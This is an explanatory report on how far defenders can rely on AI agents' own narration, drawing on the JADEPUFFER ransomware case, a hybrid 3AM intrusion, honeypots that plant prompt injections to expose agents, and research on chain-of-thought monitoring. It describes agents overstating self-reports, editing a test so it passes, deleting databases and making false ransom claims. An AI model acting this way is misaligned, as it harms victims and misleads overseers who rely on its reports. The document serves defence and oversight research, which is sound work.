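# What AI agents write about their own actions, and how far security teams can rely on it

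## What agents write while they work

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps. It calls tools, such as a command line or a file editor, and reads the results before it acts again. It also writes a lot of prose as it works, including code comments, plans, progress notes and a closing message about the outcome. Narration here means any natural-language text that an agent writes about its own aims, reasons or actions during a task.

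Security teams have begun to treat agents' narration of their work as evidence. In July 2026 the cloud-security company Sysdig reported on ransomware whose code contained explanations of its aims, and Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, urged defenders to use such text for detection and triage. Developers who delegate work to agents also rely on narration, often reading little more than the closing message. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) point out in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* that engineers used to design the displays and logs through which people followed an automated system. An agent's account of its work, however, comes from the same process that did the work.

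### The agent loop

Agents work in a cycle, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An ordinary program called the harness combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into a single text, the prompt. The model reads the prompt and either writes a message for the user or requests a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model writes a message without requesting a tool.

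Each new prompt includes the conversation so far, so the model's earlier text becomes part of the input to its later decisions. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a condensed version. The final message of a long run may therefore be based on a shortened history.

In an invented example, a developer tells an agent that the test for invoice totals fails and asks for a fix. The model begins with reasoning text, also called its chain of thought, which is what a model writes before it answers or acts: "Expected 10.15, got 10.14. Probably rounding. Check how the total is computed." It then states a plan: find the cause, correct it, run all the tests. It asks the harness to open invoice.py, reads it, and writes a progress note for the developer: "The code cuts off the third decimal. Changing it to round." In the edit, it includes a code comment, "Round half up so that totals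 match the printed invoice." It writes a short script to check the change, and the script prints a status line, "Rounding check passed." The agent runs the invoice test, which now passes, and saves the change to the project's history with the commit message "Fix rounding in invoice totals." It finishes with a self-report, the closing message about what it did and the result: "I fixed the rounding error, and all tests pass."

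The harness keeps an action log, a record of the commands the agent ran and the tool calls it made. For this task the log has five entries: opened invoice.py, edited invoice.py, ran the check script, ran the invoice test, committed the change. The agent never ran the full set of tests, so it claimed more in its self-report than it had checked.

That comparison is possible only because the model does not write the action log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich rely on the same contrast in their study of 5,851 stored coding sessions, in which the agent writes its plan and its report while the surrounding software records each tool call as it happens. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose capturing the calls at three points. A proxy would copy every message between the agent and its tool servers, a trap in the command shell would log each command before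 it runs, and a background process would watch for changed files. The agent could read the logs but not alter them.

An action log still contains words that the model chose. If a command includes a comment, the log is good evidence that the command ran, but the comment is still narration. The session log usually keeps a single run's narration and tool calls in one file, along with the user's prompts.

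An agent may leave more than one plan. Some harnesses give the model a task-list tool, and the model may also write out its next steps in prose. In the 535 sessions where Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found both, the two plans overlapped poorly, with an average agreement score of 0.275 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The agents typically wrote the task list early, in the terms of the user's request, and the prose plan later, after reading the code. Anyone checking whether an agent kept to its plan has to decide which plan to use.

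### Why models comment their code

Comments are the part of these texts that an outsider is most likely to see, because they are part of the code. Clark observes that language models annotate disposable one-line commands by default, whereas human attackers do not. Humans have no reason to, since a comment is for later readers and a command typed once and thrown away has none.

Models comment their code partly because they learn to write it largely from published code, which people wrote for others to read and maintain. *Code Needs Comments* (2024) measured comments as a share of the characters in a large training collection and noted that the share exceeds 40% in some high-quality projects. *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?* (2024) says that hard problems in the training material tend to have more comments, and suggests that this is why models comment more on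 difficult tasks.

Comments also affect the model that writes them. A model produces text in order, so a comment at the top of a program becomes context for the code below it. Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Talking to Itself While Coding* by placing comments from three strong models at the head of solutions by four weaker ones. Where the strong model's own solution was right, its comments raised the weaker model's success rate by 17.2 percentage points on average. Comments from an unrelated problem lowered it by 20.8 points. When the researchers made one step of a correct comment block wrong, the gain disappeared. Models evidently follow the comments in front of them, so a defender has some reason to take a comment as a guide to the code beneath it. It is much less clear that models benefit from their own comments, since prompting the weaker models to write better ones recovered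 at most about 24% of the gain.

How much models comment by default varies widely. Pan and colleagues tested 88 models on competition-style programming problems and found that comments made up more than a fifth of the output for 45.5% of the models, and less than 2% for 10.2% of them. For two models with nearly identical scores, the shares were 0.1% and 71.4%. Many comments also just restate the next line of code. Someone looking for intent needs the comments that explain a choice, and these made up 18% to 41% of comment lines among models that solved around 60% of the problems.

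People also comment their code when it is meant to last or be graded. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Code via Approximated Task Conditioning* (2025) compared solutions to programming exercises and found frequent comments from both humans and models. The difference is even less clear when people and models write code together. In *The RealHumanEval* (2024), programmers with a model's autocomplete added 0.85 comments on average, compared with 0.41 for those working alone, partly because people write comments to prompt the model. Clark's contrast therefore applies specifically to throwaway commands. It is plausible, but it is a practitioner's observation and is not based on a count.

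### What a defender gets to see

A defender's access to an agent's narration depends on who runs the agent. If an attacker runs it, the defender has only what reached the victim's systems or what the attacker left behind. This usually means payloads, which are code that an attacker gets a victim's machine to run, and the victim's own system records. Sysdig's researchers, for example, had the payloads with their comments but, as Clark acknowledges, could not see the instructions that the attacker had given the agent. An organisation that runs its own agents can store nearly everything.

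| Record | From an attacker's agent | From one's own agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text | Missing, unless the attacker leaves a session log behind | Raw, summarised or missing, depending on the provider |
| Stated plan, progress notes, self-report | Missing, with the same exception | Available to store, though some providers blank the progress notes by default |
| Comments and status lines in code | Present in any code that reaches the victim | Available to store |
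| Commit messages | Present if the agent commits to the victim's repository | Available to store |
| Action log | Only the part that the victim's own logging caught | Complete, if the harness or other software keeps it |

The main gap on the right-hand side is reasoning text. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Thinking* documentation for its Claude models lists no setting that returns the raw chain of thought. Customers can request a summary written by a different model, but the newer Claude models return no reasoning text by default. The full reasoning comes back with each response, encrypted so that the customer cannot read it. Several recent Claude models also write progress updates between tool calls for the person watching. Customers can get these only as summaries, and by default the field is empty. The models write fewer updates in long chains of tool calls, where an investigator would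 probably most want them.

OpenAI similarly withholds the raw reasoning, supplies summaries only to customers who opt in, and returns the reasoning as opaque or encrypted items. It reports the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the model used for reasoning, so an operator can see how much text is missing. For some models it also recommends labelling messages as either "commentary", written along the way, or "final_answer", which helps a reader tell a progress note from a self-report. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, customers get only the final output unless they ask for summaries, and a summary may come back empty when the model reasoned little.

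By contrast, the Chinese developer DeepSeek returns the chain of thought itself in a separate field of its interface, according to its *Thinking Mode* documentation, stored in August 2026. A sample run there gives an idea of what customers miss without this text. A user asks for tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou. At the first step, the agent writes in both the reasoning text and the visible message that it must look up the date. At the second step, the visible message is blank, and the agent's reason for requesting the forecast for 20 April appears only in the reasoning text.

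Stored sessions often lack the agent's reasoning. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied sessions that came mostly from Anthropic's coding agent and found reasoning text in only 11.5% of them. The typical entry was 40 characters long, which they take as a sign that the entries are summaries rather than verbatim reasoning.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish four levels of access to a model: its internal computation, its raw reasoning text, a processed version of that text, and an explanation written for users. They warn that summarising the reasoning can remove the hedging, backtracking and self-correction that a reader needs to judge confidence, and can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. They did not test this, since their experiments used only models whose internals and raw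 reasoning they could access. Still, defenders should note which level a text came from before drawing conclusions from it.

### Accuracy, faithfulness and monitorability

Security teams can ask three questions about this text. The first is whether an agent or a person wrote it. The second is whether it is accurate, meaning that it matches the agent's actions and their results. The third is whether it is faithful, meaning that the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the agent's decision.

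The invoice task shows how a message can be accurate but unfaithful. Suppose the agent leaves the faulty code alone and changes the test to expect 10.14. It writes, "I changed the expected total because the specification says to round down. The invoice test now passes." The message is accurate, since the specification does contain that rule and the action log shows the edit and the passing test. The developer then deletes the rule from the specification and repeats the task many times. The agent makes the same edit every time, which suggests that the rule had little influence on the decision and that the stated reason was unfaithful.

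The message would still be useful to a monitor, a person or program that reads an agent's narration, actions or both and raises an alert. A monitor looking for agents that tamper with tests would catch this one from the message's first sentence. Monitorability is how well a reader of the narration can predict or catch a given kind of behaviour, whether or not every stated reason is faithful.

The original ending of the task had a different problem. The agent may have given its true reason for changing the rounding, but it had no basis for claiming that all tests pass. A monitor that reads only the self-report cannot detect this, while one that also reads the action log can. Monitorability always depends on the behaviour, on who or what is reading, and on how much they can read.

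Vispute and Kadam describe two comparable cases from the investigation of computer outages. In one deployment, an agent reported searching the Montreal region, but its tool call named Ashburn. Comparing the report with the action log exposes this inaccuracy. In the second case, which is hypothetical, an agent checks the same network component in two runs, once because it is working through every layer in order and once because it spotted a telling code in an error message. The tool calls are identical, so even a complete action log can't show which reason the agent had.

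Researchers measure faithfulness and monitorability in different ways, so two papers' faithfulness figures may not be comparable. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) defines faithfulness as an accurate description of the model's internal computation, but tests it by measuring whether the reasoning text helps an observer predict the model's answer to a related question. Li and colleagues examine the model's internal activity, and count a stated step as faithful only if that activity encodes the step and the encoding contributes to the output. For monitorability, they test whether a monitor beats a simple baseline on cases it has not seen.

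Li and colleagues also show that reasoning text may reflect how a model reached its answer even when other models can't reliably judge whether the analysis is correct. They gave an open model 200 pieces of code and asked whether each contained a vulnerability. Suppressing an internal signal associated with identifying a vulnerability changed the model's answer in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed randomly chosen signals. This is modest evidence that the step described in the reasoning text played a part in the answer. A jury of three OpenAI models then judged the analyses, using the code, the reasoning text, the answer and a reference answer. Its verdicts matched the human label 42% of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have matched it 53% of the time.

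A second experiment, which added hints that appealed to authority, had the opposite result. A monitor correctly distinguished cases where a hint changed the model's answer from cases where it did not. But seven analyses of the model's internals did not isolate a compact mechanism for the change, so it remains unverified whether the reasoning text is faithful. The monitor's success also means little, because a rule that used only the final answer did just as well.

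## Reading an attacker's code for intent

After an attack, a defender who has captured payloads wants to know what the attacker was after and how much damage the attack did. The fullest public case of using an agent's comments to answer these questions is the ransomware attack that Sysdig reported on 1 July 2026, whose operator it named JADEPUFFER. Sysdig assessed the attack as the first documented case of ransomware that a language model ran from start to finish. Nearly everything public about it comes from Sysdig. Brandefense's *Agentic Ransomware* (2026) noted that, as of October, no government agency or independent authority had confirmed the incident.

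### The first attack

The operator got in through a server running Langflow, an open-source tool for building applications with language models. A missing login check let anyone on the internet run Python code on the server. The agent sent its payloads this way, and Clark counted more than 600 of them.

The agent first surveyed the server and searched it for passwords, cloud credentials, cryptocurrency wallets and access keys for AI services. It copied Langflow's own database, scanned the internal network and opened a file store that still had its default password. It also scheduled a task that contacted the attacker's infrastructure every 30 minutes.

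The main target was a separate production server, which ran a MySQL database and Nacos, a service that holds configuration settings for other programs. The agent logged in to MySQL with an administrator's password, though it is not known how it got the password. It attacked Nacos through a login flaw from 2021 and a default signing key that had been public since 2020, and gave itself an administrator account. When the first version of that account failed, it had a working one within 31 seconds. It then spent about eight minutes looking for a way to get from the database into the underlying machine. Finally, it encrypted 1,342 configuration items, deleted the originals and their history, left a ransom note in a new database table and deleted whole databases.

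Sysdig saw much more of this than most victims would. Clark mentions a stolen file that landed "inside the jail" and text planted for the attacker to read, which suggests that the Langflow server was a decoy fitted with recording software, although Sysdig does not describe it that way. The evidence about the database server consists of payloads captured on the Langflow side, which show what the agent tried to do but give no comparable view of the results.

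### What the comments gave a reader

The agent's most revealing comment was above a list of databases it was about to delete, including ones for customers and users. The agent called them "High-ROI databases to drop", meaning those with a high return on investment, and said it had already backed up the data to another server. In a message accompanying another deletion, it gave the database's size as the reason.

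Other comments labelled individual steps. While looking for a way out of the database, the agent numbered its tests and wrote what each one checked, such as whether it could write a file. It ended that stage by printing "Cleaned" and leaving a small marker file. Clark takes the marker as a sign that an agent was finishing one task before starting the next.

An experienced analyst could have learned much of this from the commands alone, because a command to delete a database is clear without a comment and the database names were in the code. The comments added the reason for choosing those databases, and they would have saved time for a reader who doesn't know MySQL. They could also mislead. The agent labelled the encryption step "Create encrypted backup of configs", which sounds like routine maintenance. Only the commands that follow, which delete the originals, make the purpose of the encrypted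 copy clear.

### Sysdig's argument

Clark argues for using narration in detection and triage because "intent is now legible". Triage means working out what an alert is about and how urgent it is. Security tools often recognise attacks by matching known code, but an agent can write new code for each target. A comment about which databases are worth destroying is suspicious whatever code surrounds it. An analyst who reads it would also learn that customer data is at risk and give the alert higher priority.

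Morin (2026), a strategist at Sysdig, makes a more qualified version of the argument in *Four ways AI has fundamentally changed the threat landscape in 2026*. Morin describes comments as patterns to hunt for rather than signatures to block, useful only to defenders who can see the payloads. Morin also expects attackers to learn to fake the exploit names that leak from their prompts into generated code. The same concern applies to comments, which are just as easy to fake.

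In the first attack, the agent sent its Python in Base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and a few symbols, so a search of the raw traffic for English phrases would have missed the comments. When the operator returned later in July, the agent delivered its first script one line at a time, then sent later scripts in encoded form for the Langflow process to decode. Clark (2026) notes in *JADEPUFFER evolves* that searches for decoding commands in the shell would miss these encoded scripts. A tool that looks for narration therefore has to read the code after it has been decoded, inside the Python process or just before it runs.

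Analysts also have little time to read an attacker's code. Sysdig's benchmark for cloud attacks, which Morin describes, allows five seconds to detect an attack, five minutes to triage it and five minutes to respond. Nobody can read 600 payloads in five minutes, so software would have to decode them and pick out the few comments worth an analyst's attention. Neither Clark nor Morin says how many attacks such software would catch or how many harmless scripts it would flag. It could raise many false alarms, since administrators also use AI to write commented scripts.

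Two months earlier, Sysdig's *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) had made a different case for focusing on intent. It described an intrusion in which an agent left a comment in Chinese meaning "See what else we can do." The comment suggests that the agent was exploring, but doesn't reveal its goal. Clark argued that durable detection depends on what an attacker is trying to do, such as read credentials or copy a database, rather than on the exact sequence of commands. Defenders can recognise such aims from behaviour, even if the agent writes nothing down.

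### Checking the claims

An agent's narration is a weaker guide to what it has already done. The table compares claims from JADEPUFFER's comments, status messages and ransom note with the evidence in Clark's report. The entries on customer data and cleaning up come from comparing the agent's words with the published code, and Clark does not discuss either.

| Claim | Where the agent made it | Evidence | Verdict |
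|---|---|---|---|
| The data is already backed up to another server | Code comment | The server's address appears nowhere else in the captured payloads, and nothing shows a transfer | Unsupported |
| The encryption is AES-256 | Ransom note | MySQL's encryption function uses AES-128 unless an administrator has changed the setting | Possibly overstated |
| All 1,342 configuration items are encrypted | Revised ransom note | The payloads encrypt the whole table and delete the original, but Clark cites no separate count | Plausible |
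| Customer and personal data is encrypted | Ransom note | The published payload encrypts only configuration settings, while others delete customer databases | Unsupported |
| Victims should pay a given Bitcoin address | Ransom note | The address is a standard documentation example and also a live wallet | Unresolved |
| Payment will restore the data | Implied by the ransom demand | The script printed the key once and never stored it | Almost certainly false |
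| The agent has cleaned up after its tests | Status message | The published code deletes a table but leaves a test file, then adds a marker file | Apparently false |

The backup claim has the largest consequences. If it were true, customer data would have been stolen as well as destroyed, and the victim might have to notify the people affected. Clark warns that the claim is only the agent's assertion. Even so, it entered Clark's list of technical indicators, which labels the address "Exfil / staging server" and which other defenders may copy into their own tools. Clark also spoke of "the staging server used for the stolen data" in an interview for CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*. On 20 July Clark again reported no evidence of data theft in either campaign.

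Whether the agent used AES-256 or AES-128 makes no practical difference to the victim, since nobody can break either by trying every key. But the mismatch does show that the agent could misdescribe code it had written itself. Someone could check the server's settings to confirm which one it used.

The Bitcoin wallet's owner is harder to identify. The wallet's address appears throughout Bitcoin's developer documentation, so a model could easily have reproduced it from its training data. But the wallet has received about 46 bitcoin, and its owner moves every deposit elsewhere immediately. Either the agent invented the payment details and the wallet belongs to a stranger, or the operator controls the wallet and gave the agent its address. Clark cannot tell which without seeing the operator's instructions.

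The script generated a random encryption key, printed it and kept no copy, so Clark concludes that the victim could not recover the configurations even by paying. The printed key might survive in a session log on the attacker's side, a possibility Clark does not discuss, but no victim could count on that. It would still be worth checking whether any of the victim's own logs had captured the output. Even with the key, the victim would recover only the configuration items and would still need backups of the deleted databases.

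In the published code, a comment beside the line that prints the key states that the script never stores or sends the key. Clark does not say whether the agent wrote the comment or Sysdig added it to explain the code. If the agent wrote it, a reader could have learned from the narration that the ransom demand was worthless, but if Sysdig added it, it is not evidence about the agent. Anyone studying narration through published reports needs the original payloads to tell an agent's comments from those added later.

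### Using narration in triage

Part of the problem is that a model writes a payload's comments and status messages before the payload runs, so they can describe the plan but not the result. A script that stops at the first error will print a message such as "Cleaned" only if the earlier commands raised no errors, but that is weak evidence that they worked, since Clark reports that one of the agent's attempts to delete a database failed silently. When an agent comments on an earlier step, as in the backup claim, it may have seen the result, but the reader cannot tell from the comment alone.

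Responders can take hypotheses from narration, but they need other evidence to assess damage. In the JADEPUFFER case, a responder could use the comment about valuable databases to decide which systems to isolate first, which would do little harm if the comment turned out to be wrong. The backup comment includes an address the responder can look up in network records. The responder should report a theft only if those records, or equally independent evidence, show a transfer large enough to account for the data. If the records are missing, theft remains possible but unconfirmed.

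The ransom note also needs checking. A victim deciding whether to pay should have someone examine the encryption code and should ask the attacker to decrypt a sample. Nothing in JADEPUFFER's note suggested that the operator might be unable to decrypt the data.

### ENCFORGE

On 20 July Clark reported that the operator had returned to the same Langflow server with ENCFORGE, a compiled ransomware program. The contact address in the ransom note matched the one from the first attack, which Clark considers the strongest link between the two attacks. Sysdig had already published that address, so an imitator could have copied it, but both attacks also came from the same IP address.

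ENCFORGE targets about 180 file types, including trained AI models, training data and the indexes that AI applications search. Clark estimates that rebuilding one production model would cost $75,000 to $500,000. The program protects its encryption key with a public key built into the code, so whoever holds the matching private key can unlock the files. ZeroFox's *JADEPUFFER and the Arrival of Agentic Ransomware Threats* interprets this as correcting the earlier mistake, and as a sign that the operator was learning between attacks.

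Compiling a program removes its comments but keeps the text it displays or uses as it runs, such as help messages, error messages and the ransom note. Most of the remaining narration was in the Python script that the agent wrote to deploy ENCFORGE. The script labelled four steps: copy the program to the host machine, scan without encrypting anything, run the program with encryption, and verify the result.

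Those labels describe the plan clearly, but it is uncertain whether the plan worked. Clark reports that the agent had failed to download ENCFORGE, and reproduces an error showing no file in the location the first step was meant to copy it from. The report does not explain how the file got there later, if it did, and gives no result for the last step, which was supposed to count the encrypted files. Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* nevertheless stated that the program "swept every model variant on shared storage in one pass", although Clark had made only a general point about what a single run would do.

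ENCFORGE's help text described its encryption method and explained how an operator could add file types to the target list. Its two examples were AI model file formats, which Clark cites as evidence that the developer designed the program to attack AI systems. The examples are reasonable evidence of purpose, but the built-in list of target files is stronger evidence because it determines what the program encrypts. The help text is less clearly an example of an agent describing its own work, since people also write help text for their programs.

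The code was also stronger evidence about data theft than any comment could be. ENCFORGE has no networking functions, so it cannot send files anywhere. The agent could still have copied data out with other tools, but Clark found no evidence that it did.

Clark recommends six ways to detect this attack, and five of them look for behaviour:

- Langflow launching other programs
- an application using the control interface for containers, the isolated environments in which many server programs run
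- someone creating a container with full access to the host machine
- a command crossing from a container into the host
- large numbers of AI files acquiring ENCFORGE's file extension

The sixth is a file signature, which does rely on text, including ENCFORGE's log messages and a sentence from its ransom note. These are fixed phrases from one program, so they would not help detect a new script that an agent improvises. An analyst would also have to unpack ENCFORGE before the signature could match, because it arrived in a compressed file of about 1.5 megabytes and the rule requires a file larger than two.

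Neither of Clark's July reports includes a rule that searches for explanatory comments, although the first advises making use of legible intent. Both mainly recommend watching what programs do and fixing the weaknesses that let the attacker in. Sysdig has a commercial interest in part of this advice because it sells runtime detection (software that watches programs as they run), and Clark points its customers to rules for several of the behaviours. The advice is still sensible, since a Langflow server normally has no reason to create containers or take control of its host.

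### Old techniques and a human operator

Some security practitioners think the agent's involvement makes little difference to defenders. According to *SANS Stay Ahead of Ransomware August 2026* (DeGrazia, 2026), Sean O'Connor, who wrote a course on cybercrime investigation, argued that if an organisation already finds and closes its exposed weaknesses, "whether it's agentic or not is irrelevant". Shane Barney of Keeper Security made a similar point in *Security Experts Discuss the Evolution of JADEPUFFER* (Alger, 2026), saying that the operator was finding ordinary weaknesses that nobody had addressed.

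The details of the attack support them. Langflow's developers had fixed the flaw in April 2025, more than a year before the attack, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had listed it as actively exploited that May. Clark accepts that none of the techniques was new. Sally Vincent of the security company Exabeam said in ITPro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading* that patching matters even more when AI can exploit old flaws faster. An up-to-date Langflow server would have blocked the entry route in both campaigns.

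That is a strong argument for spending on prevention first, but it does not show that narration is useless once prevention has failed, which is the situation Clark has in mind. A responder who arrives halfway through an attack still has to decide which database to protect, and a comment naming the next targets could help.

The critics also object to treating the agent as the attacker. Clark told CyberScoop that a person had set up the operation, provided its servers and chosen the victim. CyberScoop adds that the database password probably came from an earlier break-in by a person, although Clark's report leaves its origin open. In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026), Aaron Walton of the security company Expel complains that many second-hand accounts overlook this human operator.

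An agent's comments can explain why it picked certain databases without revealing why the operator picked the victim or what the operator told the agent to do. This leaves room for different interpretations of the lost encryption key. Walton attributes the loss to an amateur who failed to make sure the agent saved the key. Walton also assumes that the Bitcoin address was not the operator's, which Clark leaves unresolved. Morin, interviewed in *AI Autopsy* (Muncaster, 2026), attributes the loss to the model and calls it incidental rather than a human design choice. Muncaster goes further in the article's summary, writing that the agent decided to make the data unrecoverable. The code shows that the script did not save the key, but without the operator's instructions or the agent's reasoning text, nobody can say whether that was an oversight or whether someone wanted the data destroyed.

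## Deciding whether an AI agent wrote it

Reports of AI-run attacks often combine three separate findings: that a model wrote the code (authorship), that a model read the result of each step and chose the next one during the attack (live control), and that no human took part. A criminal who gets a script from a chatbot and runs it by hand leaves evidence of authorship but not of live control. If the same criminal has an agent attack a victim and checks on it twice a day, the attack involves both authorship and live control, but a human still took part.

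Investigators can establish that a model wrote the code by examining its comments, its structure or any mistakes typical of a model writing from memory. To show that an agent was directing the attack as it happened, they need a timed sequence of actions in which later steps depend on results that nobody could have predicted. To show that no human took part, they would need evidence from the attacker's side, such as the agent's instructions, its session logs or the model provider's records. The victim's systems record only the commands that arrive, which look the same whether or not a person approved them.

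These distinctions affect how a defender responds. A model controlling an attack live may retry a failed step within seconds, and text on the victim's server may influence what it does next. If a person is behind the attack, someone may hold a decryption key, and the police have someone to look for.

### Sysdig's four lines of evidence

Clark gives four lines of evidence that a model drove the JADEPUFFER attack. The first is the narration in the payloads, which supports the claim that a model wrote them. It is weaker evidence that a model was controlling the attack live, because a person could have generated commented scripts in advance. The remark about one database being the largest is slightly stronger evidence of live control, since whoever wrote it apparently already knew something about the victim's data.

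The second line of evidence is how quickly the attacker repaired its mistakes. Clark gives exact times for the creation of the administrator account on Nacos, the configuration service:

| Time (UTC) | Step |
|---|---|
| 19:34:24 | Adds an account, using a separate Python process to compute the password hash |
| 19:34:36 | Tries to log in and fails |
| 19:34:48 | Tests the default password and computes a hash for a simpler one |
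| 19:35:07 | Deletes the account and recreates it, computing the hash within the main script |
| 19:35:18 | Logs in |

The 31 seconds run from the failed login to the corrective script at 19:35:07. Clark thinks the login probably failed because the separate process could not find the library that computes hashes, so the database stored a blank. The corrective script loaded the library directly and printed its version number, a check that makes sense only if whoever wrote it suspected the library. Clark argues that a person would need much longer to read the error, find the cause and write 15 lines of code.

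A fixed script can also try alternatives quickly, but its author would have to anticipate each fault, so repairs that match the specific problem are strong evidence of live control. Clark describes several others. When a file store replied in a different format from the one requested, the next payload could read that format. When a database could not be deleted because other data depended on it, the next payload switched off the rule blocking the deletion. A person relaying messages between a chatbot and the server might have managed gaps of 12 and 19 seconds once or twice, but is unlikely to have kept that up across more than 600 payloads.

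The July follow-up shows the same pattern. While building a tool to break out of a container, the agent produced new versions at intervals of 22 to 63 seconds. It then took 2 minutes and 24 seconds to produce the version that added live encryption. Clark does not discuss that pause. A person may have been approving the encryption, or the agent may have been waiting for the previous version to finish.

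The third line of evidence is the agent's response to planted text. Clark reports that the agent read free text on the target and then acted in a way that made sense only if it had understood it, and that this happened again in sessions weeks apart. A pattern-matching scanner could not do that, although a person could. Together with the speed of the repairs, the response is evidence of live control. But Clark published neither the text nor the action, so outsiders cannot judge how specific the response was.

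The fourth signal is the Bitcoin address in the ransom note. It could have come from the model's training data or from the operator, so it should not count as evidence of AI authorship or of human involvement. Clark's 20 July summary of the case for autonomy included the other three signals but not the address.

None of this rules out human involvement. Clark has said that a person set up the operation and chose the victim, and the follow-up contains further signs of a human operator. Clark interprets the purpose-built ransomware as investment in reusable tools between campaigns. A label in the deployment script suggests that the operator was tracking this server as one of several targets.

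Model providers can see more of the attacker's side. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. AI directly executed or orchestrated most of the cyber operations, but humans still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. In a Russian espionage operation, the human mainly stepped in to refine the written instructions that drove the agents' workflows. Northwave's *How AI Is Changing the Ransomware Kill Chain* (2026) describes a similar arrangement from the incident responders' side, in which a Claude agent under the attacker's control autonomously carried out a significant part of one ransomware attack.

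### Dividing an attack between a person and a model

A person and a model can also take turns running an attack. Between 10 and 19 September 2026, an affiliate of the 3AM ransomware group broke into the network of a group of UK schools, reached 50 machines and encrypted 37 (Coker, 2026, *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate Compromise*). The security company Bitdefender investigated, and Baciu concluded in *3AM Hits European Schools* that a person ran some parts of the attack while an AI agent appeared to run others.

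Baciu distinguishes "AI-generated" attacks, in which a model writes the malware, from "AI-assisted" ones, in which human engineers use a model to build tools faster. Both terms describe how the malware was made. In an "AI-operated" attack, the model carries out the intrusion itself, which corresponds to live control. Baciu calls the 3AM case a hybrid because it did not fit any one category.

The main evidence is the timing of commands on 13 September. The attacker ran a command in PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool, and ran it again unchanged 41 seconds later. After another 49 seconds the attacker changed a single call, and 47 seconds after that abandoned PowerShell and rewrote the command for an older tool. Baciu expects a person to take noticeably longer over a complete rewrite than over a small edit, but across nine retries the delay stayed between 40 and 101 seconds regardless of how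 much had changed.

Minutes passed before new tasks began. The commands before the retries were simpler and came two to sixteen minutes apart, about the pace of someone reading output and deciding what to do. Baciu therefore infers that a person chose the tasks and a model handled the retries.

The commands also suggest that a model wrote them. One contacted the schools' backup software using a port and a login method that did not match the manufacturer's documentation, a mistake Baciu considers typical of writing from memory. The scripts also labelled their own output, left confirmation files and went through numbered revisions.

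The timing argument is weaker here than in the JADEPUFFER case because the retries were much slower. In 40 seconds or more, a person could paste an error into a chatbot and copy back the answer, and the delay would depend little on the size of the change. An experienced intruder with a list of prepared alternatives might produce similar timings. Baciu acknowledges the chatbot possibility. Bitdefender had no access to the attacker's machine, so it could not identify the model or rule out a person copying and pasting. If a person was doing this, the fixes still came from the model, but the person saw every command before it ran.

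Baciu also suggests that a model helped link the schools' separate account directories so that an account from one could log in to another. The attacker set up the links, ran a series of tests and restarted the service that keeps the connection secure. Baciu bases the suggestion mainly on the work being repetitive and suited to a model, and labels it an interpretation, not a finding. Coker omits that caveat and presents the same work as the clearest example of a human and an AI sharing the attack.

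### Setting a trap for agents

A defender can test for live control during an attack instead of inferring it afterwards. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, runs decoy servers (honeypots) that accept remote logins. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes a test that combines planted instructions with response times.

The researchers put the instructions in the login banner, in the output of common commands and in files an intruder might open, as prompt injections (text that a model may treat as an instruction). Unlike a conventional attack program, an agent may follow them. If the visitor complies, the honeypot sends a second injection asking for its original instructions. In trials with agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, injections presented as an important message redirected the agents every time, but extracted their instructions only 40% of the time.

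A curious person could also follow the planted instructions, so Reworr and Volkov use response time to separate people from agents. Their test agents usually replied within 1.7 seconds and averaged 1.2, whereas a person needs several seconds to read and type. Speed cannot separate agents from conventional attack programs, which replied even faster, in 0.67 seconds on average. One visitor followed planted instructions but had a median response time of 4.3 seconds and often took more than 10. The researchers thought this visitor was probably a person, though they could not rule out a slow agent.

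In about its first three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 interactions and eight potential agents. By December 2025, the date of the latest data on Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* dashboard, the totals had risen to 16,629,593 interactions and 14 potential agents. Three of the 14 also passed the timing test, and the dashboard lists them as confirmed. The 14 detections came from seven internet addresses, so they may represent fewer than 14 separate agents.

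These counts are probably too low to estimate how often agents attack. The honeypot misses any agent that ignores the planted instructions, and the 1.7-second limit comes from tests of a 2024 model. JADEPUFFER's gaps of 12 and 19 seconds would have looked human under that limit, as would 3AM's retries. The servers also attract attackers who scan the internet for remote logins, rather than those who choose a particular organisation. A positive result is still useful because it is direct evidence of live control and does not depend on comments, but it is little help in judging whether a person is supervising the agent.

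### How well software recognises AI-written code

Software that detects AI-written code can only help establish who wrote it, and its accuracy varies widely. In *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life*, Djire (2026) compared human and AI solutions to 18 programming problems. Two dedicated detectors, DetectCodeGPT and GPT-Sniffer, labelled almost everything as AI-written. They recognised none of the human programs, and their accuracy was 50% because half of each test set was AI-written.

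General-purpose models sometimes did better. GPT-5-mini was right 76–96% of the time, depending on which AI system had written the code. When Djire told it to examine comments, names, keywords and libraries first, its accuracy fell to 43–77%. The same instruction raised Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy from 33–71% to 49–94%. An analyst who asks a chatbot whether a script looks AI-written could therefore get a different answer by switching chatbots or rewording the question.

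Djire argues that the detectors failed because they become obsolete as models change. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the test included code from ChatGPT, which GPT-Sniffer was built to recognise. Applying the detectors to an unfamiliar set of programs may explain more of the failure. The test also included only 18 human solutions, so one misjudged program changes the error rate for human code by more than five percentage points.

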